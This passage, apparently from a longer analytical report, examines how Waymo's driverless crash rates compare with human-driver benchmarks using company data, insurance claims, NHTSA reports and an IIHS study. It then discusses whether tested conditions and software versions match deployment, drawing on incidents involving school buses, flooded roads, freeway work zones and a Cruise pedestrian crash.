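| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
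| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. The IIHS data suggest that other drivers usually run into the Waymo, which limits how many of these crashes better driving software can prevent.

Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared the company's crash rates with human benchmarks in two papers. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (2023) found 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. Its successor, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covered 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the 2025 paper's main results as 85% fewer crashes with a suspected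 serious injury, 96% fewer at intersections, 92% fewer with pedestrians, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists.

Those percentages have barely changed since, although about four-fifths of the current mileage is newer than the paper. If the early results had been luck, Waymo's crash rates should have moved closer to the human rate as the miles accumulated. Only the reduction in serious injuries changed much, growing from 85% to 95%, and that comparison is still based on very few Waymo crashes.

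### Insurance claims

Insurance data can include crashes that are missing from police records. People who hold an insured driver responsible for damage or an injury can demand payment through a liability claim, and they have a financial reason to do so even if they never called the police. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, is a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. It compares claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same postal areas. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

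The larger study, which was still in peer review when Waymo published its June 2026 figures, followed a peer-reviewed study of 3.8 million miles. In that earlier study, property claims were 76% lower and there were no injury claims.

Claims mostly reflect liability for crashes rather than involvement in them. A driver who is hit from behind while waiting at a light has been in a crash but will rarely face a successful claim. A car that is often hit but seldom at fault should therefore do better on claims than on crashes, as Waymo's cars do. The claims study supports the view that Waymo's cars cause few crashes. The total number of crashes also matters to someone deciding whether to allow the cars onto a street, because a driving style that surprises other drivers could lead to collisions for which the robotaxi is not liable.

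### The federal crash-reporting order

Researchers outside the companies depend on crash reports that NHTSA requires under its Standing General Order. The order covers crashes that happen while automation is on or within 30 seconds after it turns off. NHTSA wrote the order to find defects and enforce recalls, and the database is awkward to use for calculating crash rates.

One crash can appear several times because companies file updates and more than one company may have to report it. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise, for example, both reported each of Cruise's crashes. The original rules set the reporting threshold at any contact. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 replaced this with minimum amounts of property damage, closer to those at which human drivers must call the police. The number of reports could therefore fall after that date even if the cars drive no differently.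 Waymo says that every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment must still be reported, so the amendment should affect counts of those crashes much less.

The largest gap in the data is mileage, which companies do not have to report. IIHS found crashes that a person might have reported to the police, 50 involving Cruise, ten involving Zoox and ten involving other companies, but could not calculate crash rates without mileage. Its researchers want NHTSA to require companies to report monthly mileage by place, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately.

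*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang 2026, preprint) works without the missing mileage by comparing the kinds of crash that driverless vehicles and human drivers have. In a national sample of human crashes, a vehicle in a rear-end crash is as likely to strike as to be struck. In the more severe rear-end crashes involving driverless vehicles, about one driverless vehicle was striking for every eight that were struck. The ratio was similar without Waymo, but that sample was so small that the true value could be almost anywhere below one in two. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human drivers. A fleet could have this favourable mix and still crash too often, so Jang's method cannot replace a crash rate.

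### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues published the most thorough independent comparison in July 2026. It is a preprint submitted to a journal, so peer reviewers may still ask for changes.

The analysis began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 separate incidents. The analysis then excluded incidents away from public roads, those in which a human was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. That left 736 crashes, 488 of which involved Waymo.

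The researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had lacked its expensive sensors and famous name. They automatically counted any crash in which an airbag deployed. A crash in which somebody complained of pain but then left the scene probably did not count. Two of the three authors had to agree on each decision, and all three discussed the cases on which they differed. They ignored the repair bill and did not treat towing as decisive, because a slight knock can disable a robotaxi's sensors. Jang's data support this, since companies reported 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other party's was.

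The answer was yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, together 22% of the total. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 per million miles over 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Its injury-crash rate was 81% lower, at 0.28 per million miles compared with 1.49 for human drivers.

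Waymo did most of its driving in Phoenix and San Francisco, while Los Angeles contributed a large share of the human miles. This could have distorted the overall comparison, since human crash rates differ between cities. Weighting each city's human rate by its share of Waymo's miles lowers the overall human rate to about 3.84 and the reduction to 67%, so the distortion is small.

Some of the results by crash type are based on very few crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, with two such crashes where about 22 were expected. They were hit from behind 40% less often, but the confidence interval just includes no difference. Crashes with cyclists were 19% more common, but there were only three, and the interval runs from 62% fewer to nearly four times as many. This result is therefore almost no help in judging whether the large reduction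 found in Waymo's much larger sample is correct.

The study's weakest point is that the researchers decided subjectively which crashes to count. If only the definite cases count, Waymo had 25 crashes and its crash rate was 88% lower than the human rate. Waymo would match the human rate only if people would have reported about 139 of the 308 driverless crashes the researchers rejected.

Police involvement provides a partial check. The federal records mention it in 16% of the crashes coded as not reportable, 42% of those coded as maybe reportable and 68% of those coded as definitely reportable. Teoh and colleagues conclude that their method probably overstated the number of crashes reported to the police, but these percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 that the study counted as possibly reportable. About 92 of the 180 were coded as not reportable, because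 that group is so large. If the same percentages apply to Waymo's driverless crashes, its total rises from 64 to about 83 and the reduction falls to roughly 59%. This estimate is cautious, because police may also attend a robotaxi crash that they would have ignored between two ordinary cars.

### Why San Francisco looks so different

| Area | Waymo to June 2026: injury crashes | IIHS, 2021–2024: police-reportable crashes | IIHS, 2021–2024: injury crashes |
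| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 0.56 vs 1.95 (−71%) | 1.10 vs 4.63 (−76%) | 0.25 vs 1.33 (−81%) |
| San Francisco | 0.67 vs 6.71 (−90%) | 1.56 vs 2.40 (−35%) | 0.31 vs 1.27 (−76%) |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 vs 2.49 (−65%) | 1.16 vs 4.01 (−71%) | 0.39 vs 1.73 (−77%) |
| Austin | 0.52 vs 3.25 (−84%) | 3.60 vs 3.48 (+4%) | 0 vs 1.42 |

Each cell gives Waymo's rate per million miles, then the human rate. The Austin result in the IIHS study comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, where human drivers would have had 1.9. (The preprint gives the difference as 3% and the press release, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), as 4%, apparently because of rounding.)

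Waymo's own figures show its largest crash reduction in San Francisco, but in the IIHS study's main comparison, the city's reduction is the smallest apart from Austin's. Much of the gap disappears when both sets of figures cover injury crashes, for which the IIHS reduction is 76%. The low figure of 35% comes from crashes without injuries, and the human data for these look incomplete. About 53% of the human crashes that police recorded in the San Francisco area involved an injury, compared with 43% in Los Angeles and 29% in Phoenix. Arizona's lower damage threshold for police reports may explain some of Phoenix's figure, but San Francisco and Los Angeles have the same threshold. The most likely explanation is that police around San Francisco record fewer minor crashes, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are.

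That leaves a gap between IIHS's 76% and Waymo's 90%, and between their human injury rates of 1.27 and 6.71. Correcting IIHS's human rate for unreported injuries would raise it only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography. IIHS used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars at the time drove roughly within the city. Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight to the dense streets where its cars spend most of their time. Waymo's own injury rate also differs between the two sources, partly because Waymo's page counts any reported injury, while IIHS left out injury crashes that people would probably not have reported.

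Waymo's weighting is the better match in principle, because a robotaxi downtown should be compared with other cars downtown. But it also gives one city a lot of influence. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. Without it, the overall reduction in injury crashes is 73% instead of 82%. Also removing the correction for unreported injuries lowers the reduction to about 60%, which is still large.

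IIHS's estimate of a 76% reduction is imprecise because it is based on only five Waymo crashes, compared with about 20 expected. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 43% to 92%, a range that includes Waymo's 90%.

### Which human drivers

The headline of Streetsblog's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) reflects a common complaint that average human driving is too low a standard. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a system safe. It shows how the cars compare with the way people actually drive, not with how well a person could drive.

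Nobody has a good crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Waymo compares its system with a model of such a driver in simulation and does not claim to have a matching rate from the road. For a rough calculation, suppose that impaired and distracted driving caused half of all human injury crashes but made up a negligible share of the miles. Excluding it would halve the benchmark, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 64%. The IIHS reduction in police-reportable crashes would fall from 68% to 37%. Careful drivers would have to avoid more than four-fifths of the average driver's injury crashes to match Waymo's current rate. Some may manage that, but like Waymo's cars, they are still exposed to other drivers' mistakes.

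Waymo's vehicles are fairly new, while many human drivers have old cars without automatic emergency braking. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark, but it explains little of the gap. The Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims, each only two points less than against all cars. These percentages imply that the newer cars had roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims than the average. Waymo's figures for automatic braking suggest an effect of similar size. The braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so fitting it to every car would cut the total by about an eighth. Against a benchmark an eighth lower, Waymo's 82% reduction would be 80%.

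Professional drivers would be a natural comparison for a taxi service, but Waymo says no public source gives their crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) attempted the comparison for San Francisco, using Uber's mileage and data on ride-hailing drivers that Cruise had published. The study found that supervised automated cars crashed about as often as human drivers, and that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often than Waymo's. Its rates, from 14 to 64 crashes per million miles, were far higher than any in police records because it counted much less severe collisions. Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles in the pilot, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

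Time of day is harder to adjust for. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data behind Waymo's benchmark are annual averages. About 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may do worse in the dark, or they may drive more at night. If they drive more at night, the average benchmark is too low for them, and one that accounted for time of day would increase Waymo's advantage. *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) combines state crash records with commercial traffic counts to build benchmarks for different hours and days. The figures on Waymo's safety page do not yet use these benchmarks.

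### Empty cars

Waymo's empty trips also lower its injury rate. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos were empty. About 19% of the crashes with an empty car involved a known or possible injury, compared with 45% of those with an occupied car. Jang compared crashes across operators and found that someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human-driven ones. The driverless figure was 44% when only occupied vehicles were counted, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

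Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is sitting behind them. Its rate of airbag crashes was 82% lower than that of human drivers, the same reduction as for injury crashes, which is good evidence that most of the improvement does not depend on empty seats. Jang's result is about the severity of crashes that have already happened, so it doesn't mean that the reduction in Waymo's crash rate should be discounted by 42%.

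Putting fewer people at risk is also a benefit, unless the empty trips add traffic. Waymo says that traffic would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel its safety advantage, but this understates its case. With an injury-crash rate 82% below the human rate, Waymo's vehicles would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced to be in as many injury crashes.

### Who supplies the data

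The advocacy group Kids and Car Safety objects in its *Letter to the Editor* that the case for robotaxis relies overwhelmingly on data from a company with "a huge financial stake". Waymo employees wrote the peer-reviewed papers, and four of the six people who wrote the Swiss Re study are listed with Waymo addresses on the 7.1-million-mile paper. The group also calls it preposterous to compare 33 million miles with the 3 trillion that Americans drive each year. This argument is much weaker, because nearly all the uncertainty in the comparison comes from the number of crashes in the smaller group.

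Waymo publishes its mileage, the identification number of every crash it counts, and its comparisons, so that others can repeat the analysis. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* reports the view that Waymo could legally disclose much less and is more open than Tesla. Waymo (2026) includes with its results a comment from Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, who said the methods give significant attention to matching the human and Waymo data.

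The IIHS study answers part of the objection because its researchers chose their own method and benchmark, but they still used Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions written by the operators. Jang had a language model read such descriptions and compared its answers with the recorded points of impact. Of 26 crashes in which the impact data showed the automated vehicle striking another, the model identified only seven, apparently because the wording led it to treat the automated vehicle as the one that was hit. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but they had the same kind of text. Reports can also leave things out. Cruise settled with NHTSA in 2024 after failing to report fully a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

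Only a very large error in the mileage would change the conclusion. For its crash rate in the IIHS study to equal the human rate, Waymo would need to have driven less than a third of the distance it claimed.

The choice of which crashes to count matters much more. In the IIHS data, Waymo's driverless cars appear in 372 of the 736 crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles. Comparing that with the human rate of 4.06 makes Waymo look 83% worse than human drivers, because the Waymo figure includes every scrape while the human figure includes only police-reported crashes. Dividing human crashes, instead of crashed vehicles, by the miles driven would also lower the human rate to about 2.3 and make Waymo look more than three times as dangerous. That second error alone would not reverse the IIHS result, since Waymo would still come out 44% better if only its 64 reportable crashes were counted.

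## Whether the roads tested match the roads of use

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is an average over the mix of quiet streets, busy junctions, darkness, rain and roadworks its cars encountered. Engineers call how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use the operational profile. The operational design domain lists the conditions in which a system may drive, but not how often they occur. Two cities could both have heavy rain on that list, even if one gets ten wet days a year and the other gets 150.

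A crash rate measured in one place applies in another only if situations occur there in similar proportions, or if the system handles them all equally well. The distance driven doesn't show whether either condition holds. A million miles on one ten-mile loop, though good evidence of safety on that loop, are almost no evidence of safety in snow, on freeways or in a country with different signs and driving habits.

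### A good average with a bad condition inside it

Suppose that human drivers and a self-driving system have these invented rates of injury crashes per million miles:

| Condition | Share of driving | Human drivers | System |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary weather | 99% | 4 | 0.5 |
| Heavy rain | 1% | 6 | 20 |
| Average | | 4.02 | 0.70 |

On average the system has 83% fewer crashes than human drivers, but in heavy rain it has more than three times as many. A test of only a million miles would probably miss this, because it would include just 10,000 miles in heavy rain. The system would average 0.2 crashes over those miles, with an 82% chance of having none. Over 100 million miles it would have about 20 crashes in heavy rain, enough to show the problem to anyone who sorted the crashes by weather, though the total would still look excellent.

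Now the company takes the same cars to a city where heavy rain makes up 20% of driving. The system's average becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 20, or 4.4 crashes per million miles. The human average becomes 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6, which is also 4.4. The system has lost its whole advantage, although neither the cars nor the human drivers have changed. A regulator who knew the rate for each condition could have calculated this before the move, so a breakdown by condition can be more useful than data from another hundred million miles in the same mix of conditions.

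### What Waymo's comparison leaves out

Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways and snow, and doesn't adjust for time of day. The surface streets it covers also look unusual. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of Waymo's driverless crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's happened on roads with a limit above 45 mph, where human drivers had at least 20% of theirs even with freeways excluded. These shares can't be converted into crash rates without the mileage for each speed limit, but they suggest that Waymo's cars spent most of their time on slower roads. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to places Waymo enters later. The climate is also unusual, since Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area, which all have long dry spells, account for 89% of the 271.3 million miles.

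Waymo's service already extends beyond the five areas in the comparison. Until November 2026, it also offered freeway trips in five of its 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

The freeway service began in November 2025 in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. At the launch, a Waymo engineering director said that crashes at freeway speeds are more severe and that construction and police activity can look different on freeways, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Construction and police activity both caused trouble within a year. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because their software might let them enter and drive in freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). Potter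 reports that more than a dozen incursions led to the recall. Waymo had stopped freeway trips in May and, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, restarted them in July.

On 5 November three Waymos drove into a closed work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that the incidents had happened after Waymo took corrective action (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo suspended freeway trips in its other markets too. At the end of the month it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes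 and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Waymo says the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The incidents do not weaken its results for surface streets, but outsiders could not use hundreds of millions of miles on those streets to predict how the cars would handle a closed freeway lane. For that, they would have needed to know how many freeway work zones the cars had encountered and how many the cars had driven into.

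### Many rare situations

Testers can plan for rain and roadworks, but some situations are too odd to list in advance, such as a loose horse on a fast road or a film crew staging a fake accident. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, calls these situations the heavy tail. Each is very rare, but there are so many kinds that together they may account for much of the remaining danger.

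The number of kinds of dangerous surprise matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Two cars each meet a dangerous surprise once every 100,000 miles. The first car's surprises come in ten kinds, each occurring once per million miles. The second car's come in 10,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion miles. Each car drives 10 million miles and meets about 100 surprises, and the engineers fix every kind they see.

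By then, fixing each problem as it turns up has removed nearly all of the first car's danger, because the car has met practically all ten kinds. The second car has met only about 100 of its 10,000 kinds, so it still has 99% of its original danger. It would still have 76% after 271 million miles, Waymo's current total.

Waymo answers doubts about unusual situations by saying that its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly meet many hard cases, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. It argues that its crash rate would not be so far below the human rate if its system could not handle many of them. This argument is right but limited. A crash rate already includes the harm from rare situations in proportion to how often they occurred, so a heavy tail of rare situations does not make the rate wrong for the same cities and conditions. The heavy tail does limit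 how quickly the rate can improve. It is also unclear what happens when the cars move somewhere with a different mix of rare situations, or when a very rare situation is also very deadly.

### Estimating what has not turned up yet

A developer's own records can show which of the two cars it has. The method goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on breaking German codes during the Second World War. They needed to estimate the chance that the next item in a sample would be of a kind they had never seen. Their estimate is roughly:

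probability that the next event is of a new type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (total number of events)

We can see why by removing one event from the record and pretending that it has just happened. It would look new only if its type occurred exactly once in the full record. Repeating this for every event gives the fraction that would look new, which is the fraction in the formula.

Suppose a fleet has driven 20 million miles and logged 400 events in which a car did something its engineers had not expected. The engineers sort these events into 120 types. Cutting in at the wrong moment near a tram stop has occurred 31 times, 25 types have occurred twice, and 60 types have occurred once. The estimated chance that the next event will be of a new type is 60/400, or about 15%. The 95% interval is about 10% to 20%, by a standard approximation. The fleet has 20 such events per million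 miles, which means about three new types per million miles. At 4 million miles a week, the engineers should expect about a dozen new types in the coming week, and that number should fall slowly as they collect more events.

In the earlier example, the first car would have about 100 events spread over ten types. Hardly any type would appear only once, so the estimate would be close to zero. The second car would have about 99 types that each appear once in 100 events, so its estimate would be 99%. The two cars have the same surprise rate, so we can distinguish them only by sorting the logged events by type.

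One weakness of the estimate is that it depends on how finely the engineers sort problems into types. If they group all school bus problems together, fewer types will appear only once than if they separate buses approached from the side from buses approached head-on. The estimate also doesn't show whether the next new type will be a nuisance or a fatal crash, and it counts only events that somebody noticed. It assumes that the cars will keep driving in the same conditions, so it is least reliable just after they move to a new city.

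### What road use revealed

Outsiders have no such logs, but crash reports give a partial view of what designers missed. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former US Navy pilot, had sorted crashes of self-driving cars in San Francisco by what went wrong. Her categories appear, with figures for California in 2023, in Cummings (2026), *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*:

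| Category | Share of crashes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes hard for an obstacle that is not there, and the vehicle behind hits it |
| Unexpected action by others | 33% | A truck reverses towards the car, which does not take defensive action |
| Missed detection | 10% | The car hits a pole or a gate |
| Planning mistake | 7% | The car passes a cyclist without allowing for how a bicycle moves |

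Cummings argues that developers had anticipated only missed detections and planning mistakes, which together account for 17% of the crashes. The failures behind the other 83% emerged only once the cars were in service. If so, a test plan based on the failures developers expected would have focused on those that caused a minority of the crashes.

The largest category is uncertain because a crash report can show that a car braked and another vehicle ran into it, but only the company's data can show that the obstacle was imaginary. The car may have braked for something real that the driver behind had not noticed, or that driver may have been too close. Cummings includes the word "possible" in the category's name, but then treats the 50% as evidence of hallucination because only about 30% of human drivers' crashes involve being struck from behind.

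Being hit from behind can make up a larger share of a fleet's crashes without happening more often. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes, 30 of which involve being hit from behind. If a self-driving fleet has 40% fewer of those over the same distance and 80% fewer of all others, it is hit from behind 18 times and has 14 other crashes. Being hit from behind then makes up 56% of its crashes, up from 30%, although it happens less often. Teoh and colleagues found a similar pattern for Waymo, whose cars were probably hit from behind less often per mile than human drivers. Across all the companies in their study, front-to-rear crashes of every kind made up 36% of crashes, so half may also be too high an estimate of the share hit from behind for self-driving cars generally.

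Her claim about what designers had anticipated is also a judgement, and it fits poorly with her remark that researchers have long known that sensors can falsely detect obstacles. The developers may have known about phantom braking but underestimated how often it would lead to a crash. That would still be a failure of the test plan that only road use could correct.

### The Cruise crash

Cummings's main example of other road users acting unexpectedly is the crash that ended Cruise's driverless service. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi detected her and braked hard but hit her, and she fell underneath. It then moved off towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She spent almost a year in hospital.

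According to Cummings, the software had predicted a collision at least seven seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The robotaxi did not slow down or sound its horn at that point, and it sped up as it approached. A careful driver who saw a person in the road and another car heading for her would probably have slowed down. The robotaxi had no sensor that could detect someone underneath it. Its camera had just detected a pedestrian and its accelerometers had registered a collision, but the software did not combine the two to infer that she might be there.

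According to Cruise's recall notice that November, the software that classifies collisions had treated this one as a side impact, and the car was programmed to respond by pulling out of traffic instead of staying where it was. That response is sensible in most crashes, since a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard. Cruise estimated that, without a fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at a rate of one every 10 million miles, a test of that length would have had a 37% chance of including no such crash.

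The designers had considered both pedestrians and collisions, but had not covered a pedestrian being thrown into the car's path by another vehicle and then trapped underneath while the car carried out its routine for a minor crash. Unusual combinations of familiar events are a large part of the heavy tail, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of events.

### Stopped school buses

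In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. A local television station broadcast a video of the incident, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

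NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after a video showed a Waymo vehicle driving around a stopped school bus. Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million driverless miles that July and was adding about 2 million a week. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA reasoned that a fleet driving that much had very likely done the same thing elsewhere.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo had to file, describes how a software change affected its cars' behavior around school buses. The cars had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

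Waymo's own monitoring had also detected a case on 22 September of a car slowing to 5 mph and then passing the bus. Its engineers traced the fault in October while looking into a rise in such events. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and decided on a formal recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. An illegal pass without a collision does not count as a crash, so none of these events affected Waymo's published crash rates.

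Reports of violations involving school buses continued, many of them from Austin. According to Government Technology, the school district there complained that one Waymo car had driven past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district said the company's updates were "clearly not working as intended".

Two more cases occurred in Austin in January 2026, two months after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of them. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A person in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also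 passed the bus.

The November update may well have fixed the fault it was written for, since this time the car did stop. But the dangerous event happened again, after a person gave a mistaken answer. The NTSB had not determined a cause for either case when it published these preliminary findings in March. Anyone checking whether a fix has worked should therefore count every occurrence of the dangerous event, whatever its cause, and compare the rate per encounter before and after the fix.

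### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek. Waymo's fleet had driven more than 220 million miles by the end of March, but San Antonio is outside the areas that the company's safety comparison covers.

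The school-bus fault had appeared with a new release, but the flooding recall covers software going back to March 2022. This weakness may have been present for four years without causing a serious incident, perhaps because most of the driving was in dry places. Cummings had already listed flooded roads among the things Waymos had driven into, in a paper published two months before the San Antonio case. She attributed these incidents to missed detection, since a laser sensor cannot measure water depth. In San Antonio, the car detected the water but then responded wrongly.

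On the same day, Waymo used weather information and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive if flooding was likely. It recalled 3,791 vehicles and began work on a permanent fix. The restrictions effectively narrowed the cars' operational design domain, and they could work only if Waymo knew about a flood in time.

A month later, on 20 May, a sudden storm flooded streets in Atlanta and stranded an empty Waymo before the National Weather Service had issued any alert or Waymo's own triggers had taken effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. A journalist riding in another Waymo got stuck three times on one trip. By her account in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), the car drove into one flooded road at normal speed, and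 later took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge although other cars were getting through in the shallower one. Twice, a customer service agent had to reverse the car out, which sounds like more than the advice that Waymo describes as remote assistance.

Waymo suspended service in six southern cities that month. The problem returned on 18 November, when several cars blocked traffic in San Francisco because they could not get through flooded streets. Waymo paused service there, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Five days later the company announced another pause, this time before the forecast storms arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Seven months after San Antonio, Waymo's main protection against floods was still to keep its cars off the road.

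Floods also break the distance calculations' assumption that what happens in one mile has no effect on another. A storm or a power cut hits every car in a city at once. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes a 2025 power cut in San Francisco that left Waymos standing in the middle of streets, and a more recent case in which at least a hundred Baidu robotaxis stopped in traffic in a Chinese city. Five hundred cars that drive through the same storm provide much less evidence than 500 cars that drive through separate storms, so testers should count storms as well as miles.

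### What to ask about coverage

An evaluator can start by listing the conditions where the system will operate, including road types, speeds, weather, hours, and local features such as trams or school buses. The developer should be able to give the test distance and number of failures for each condition. If the mix of conditions in testing differs from the mix in the new place, the evaluator can reweight the failure rates, as in the rain example. A condition with very few test miles needs its own confidence bound, however good the overall average is.

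For specific situations, the number of encounters is more useful than the distance driven. By the rule of three, a fleet that has met 300 stopped school buses without illegally passing any could still have a failure rate as high as one in 100. In a city where the fleet meets 1,000 such buses a week, that could mean ten illegal passes a week. To support a rate of no more than one a year, the developer would need about 156,000 encounters without a failure, which would take three years at that pace. Waymo's safety page gives miles by city and crashes by type, but not how many school buses, flooded lanes or work zones its cars have met, so outsiders cannot make this calculation.

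The developer should also name the conditions that its cars have never met, or have met only a few times, and explain what a car will do if it meets one. If the car is supposed to stay away, as with Waymo and floods, the judge needs to know how it will recognise the condition in time and what happens if the warning comes late. If the car is supposed to stop and ask for help, the judge needs to know how often the person who replies is wrong and where the car waits. For situations that nobody has thought of, the developer can at least disclose how many types of unexpected event it has logged, how many of those types have occurred only once, and how it sorted the events into types.

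## Whether the system tested is the system deployed

A fleet's total mileage usually comes from many versions of its software. The distance calculations assume that the chance of a failure is the same in every mile, so they treat the total as the record of a single system. Lorenzo Strigini, who helped define ultra-high reliability in 1993, defended RAND's conclusion in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a mailing-list discussion. He described the assumption there as "invariance in a system and the way it is used".

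The self-driving system deployed is rarely the same as the one tested, because developers retrain their networks on new data, release software to fix faults, replace sensors and enter new cities. The effects of retraining are especially hard to judge. A conventional fix changes a few lines of code that a reviewer can compare with the old ones, but retraining can alter any of a network's millions of internal numbers, so the car may behave differently in situations the engineers never meant to affect. Any release can have side effects that earlier driving did not reveal. Waymo's cars had covered more than 100 million driverless miles before a release in September 2025 introduced a fault involving school buses.

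In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo researchers Schwall, Daniel and colleagues left out the company's first driverless trip on public roads, in Austin in 2015, because the vehicle and its operating conditions had since changed. They also said that their results mainly described the software of 2019.

If a release stays in service for six weeks while the fleet drives 4 million miles a week, it covers 24 million miles. Human drivers would have about 90 injury crashes over that distance at Waymo's average benchmark, so the company could show a large reduction in injuries for that release alone. But human drivers would cause only about 0.26 deaths at RAND's rate, so a release with no deaths could still have a true death rate more than eleven times as high as theirs. A company can therefore renew its evidence on injuries with each major release, but to make any claim about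 deaths, it has to combine miles from different versions and justify doing so.

### Carrying an old record over

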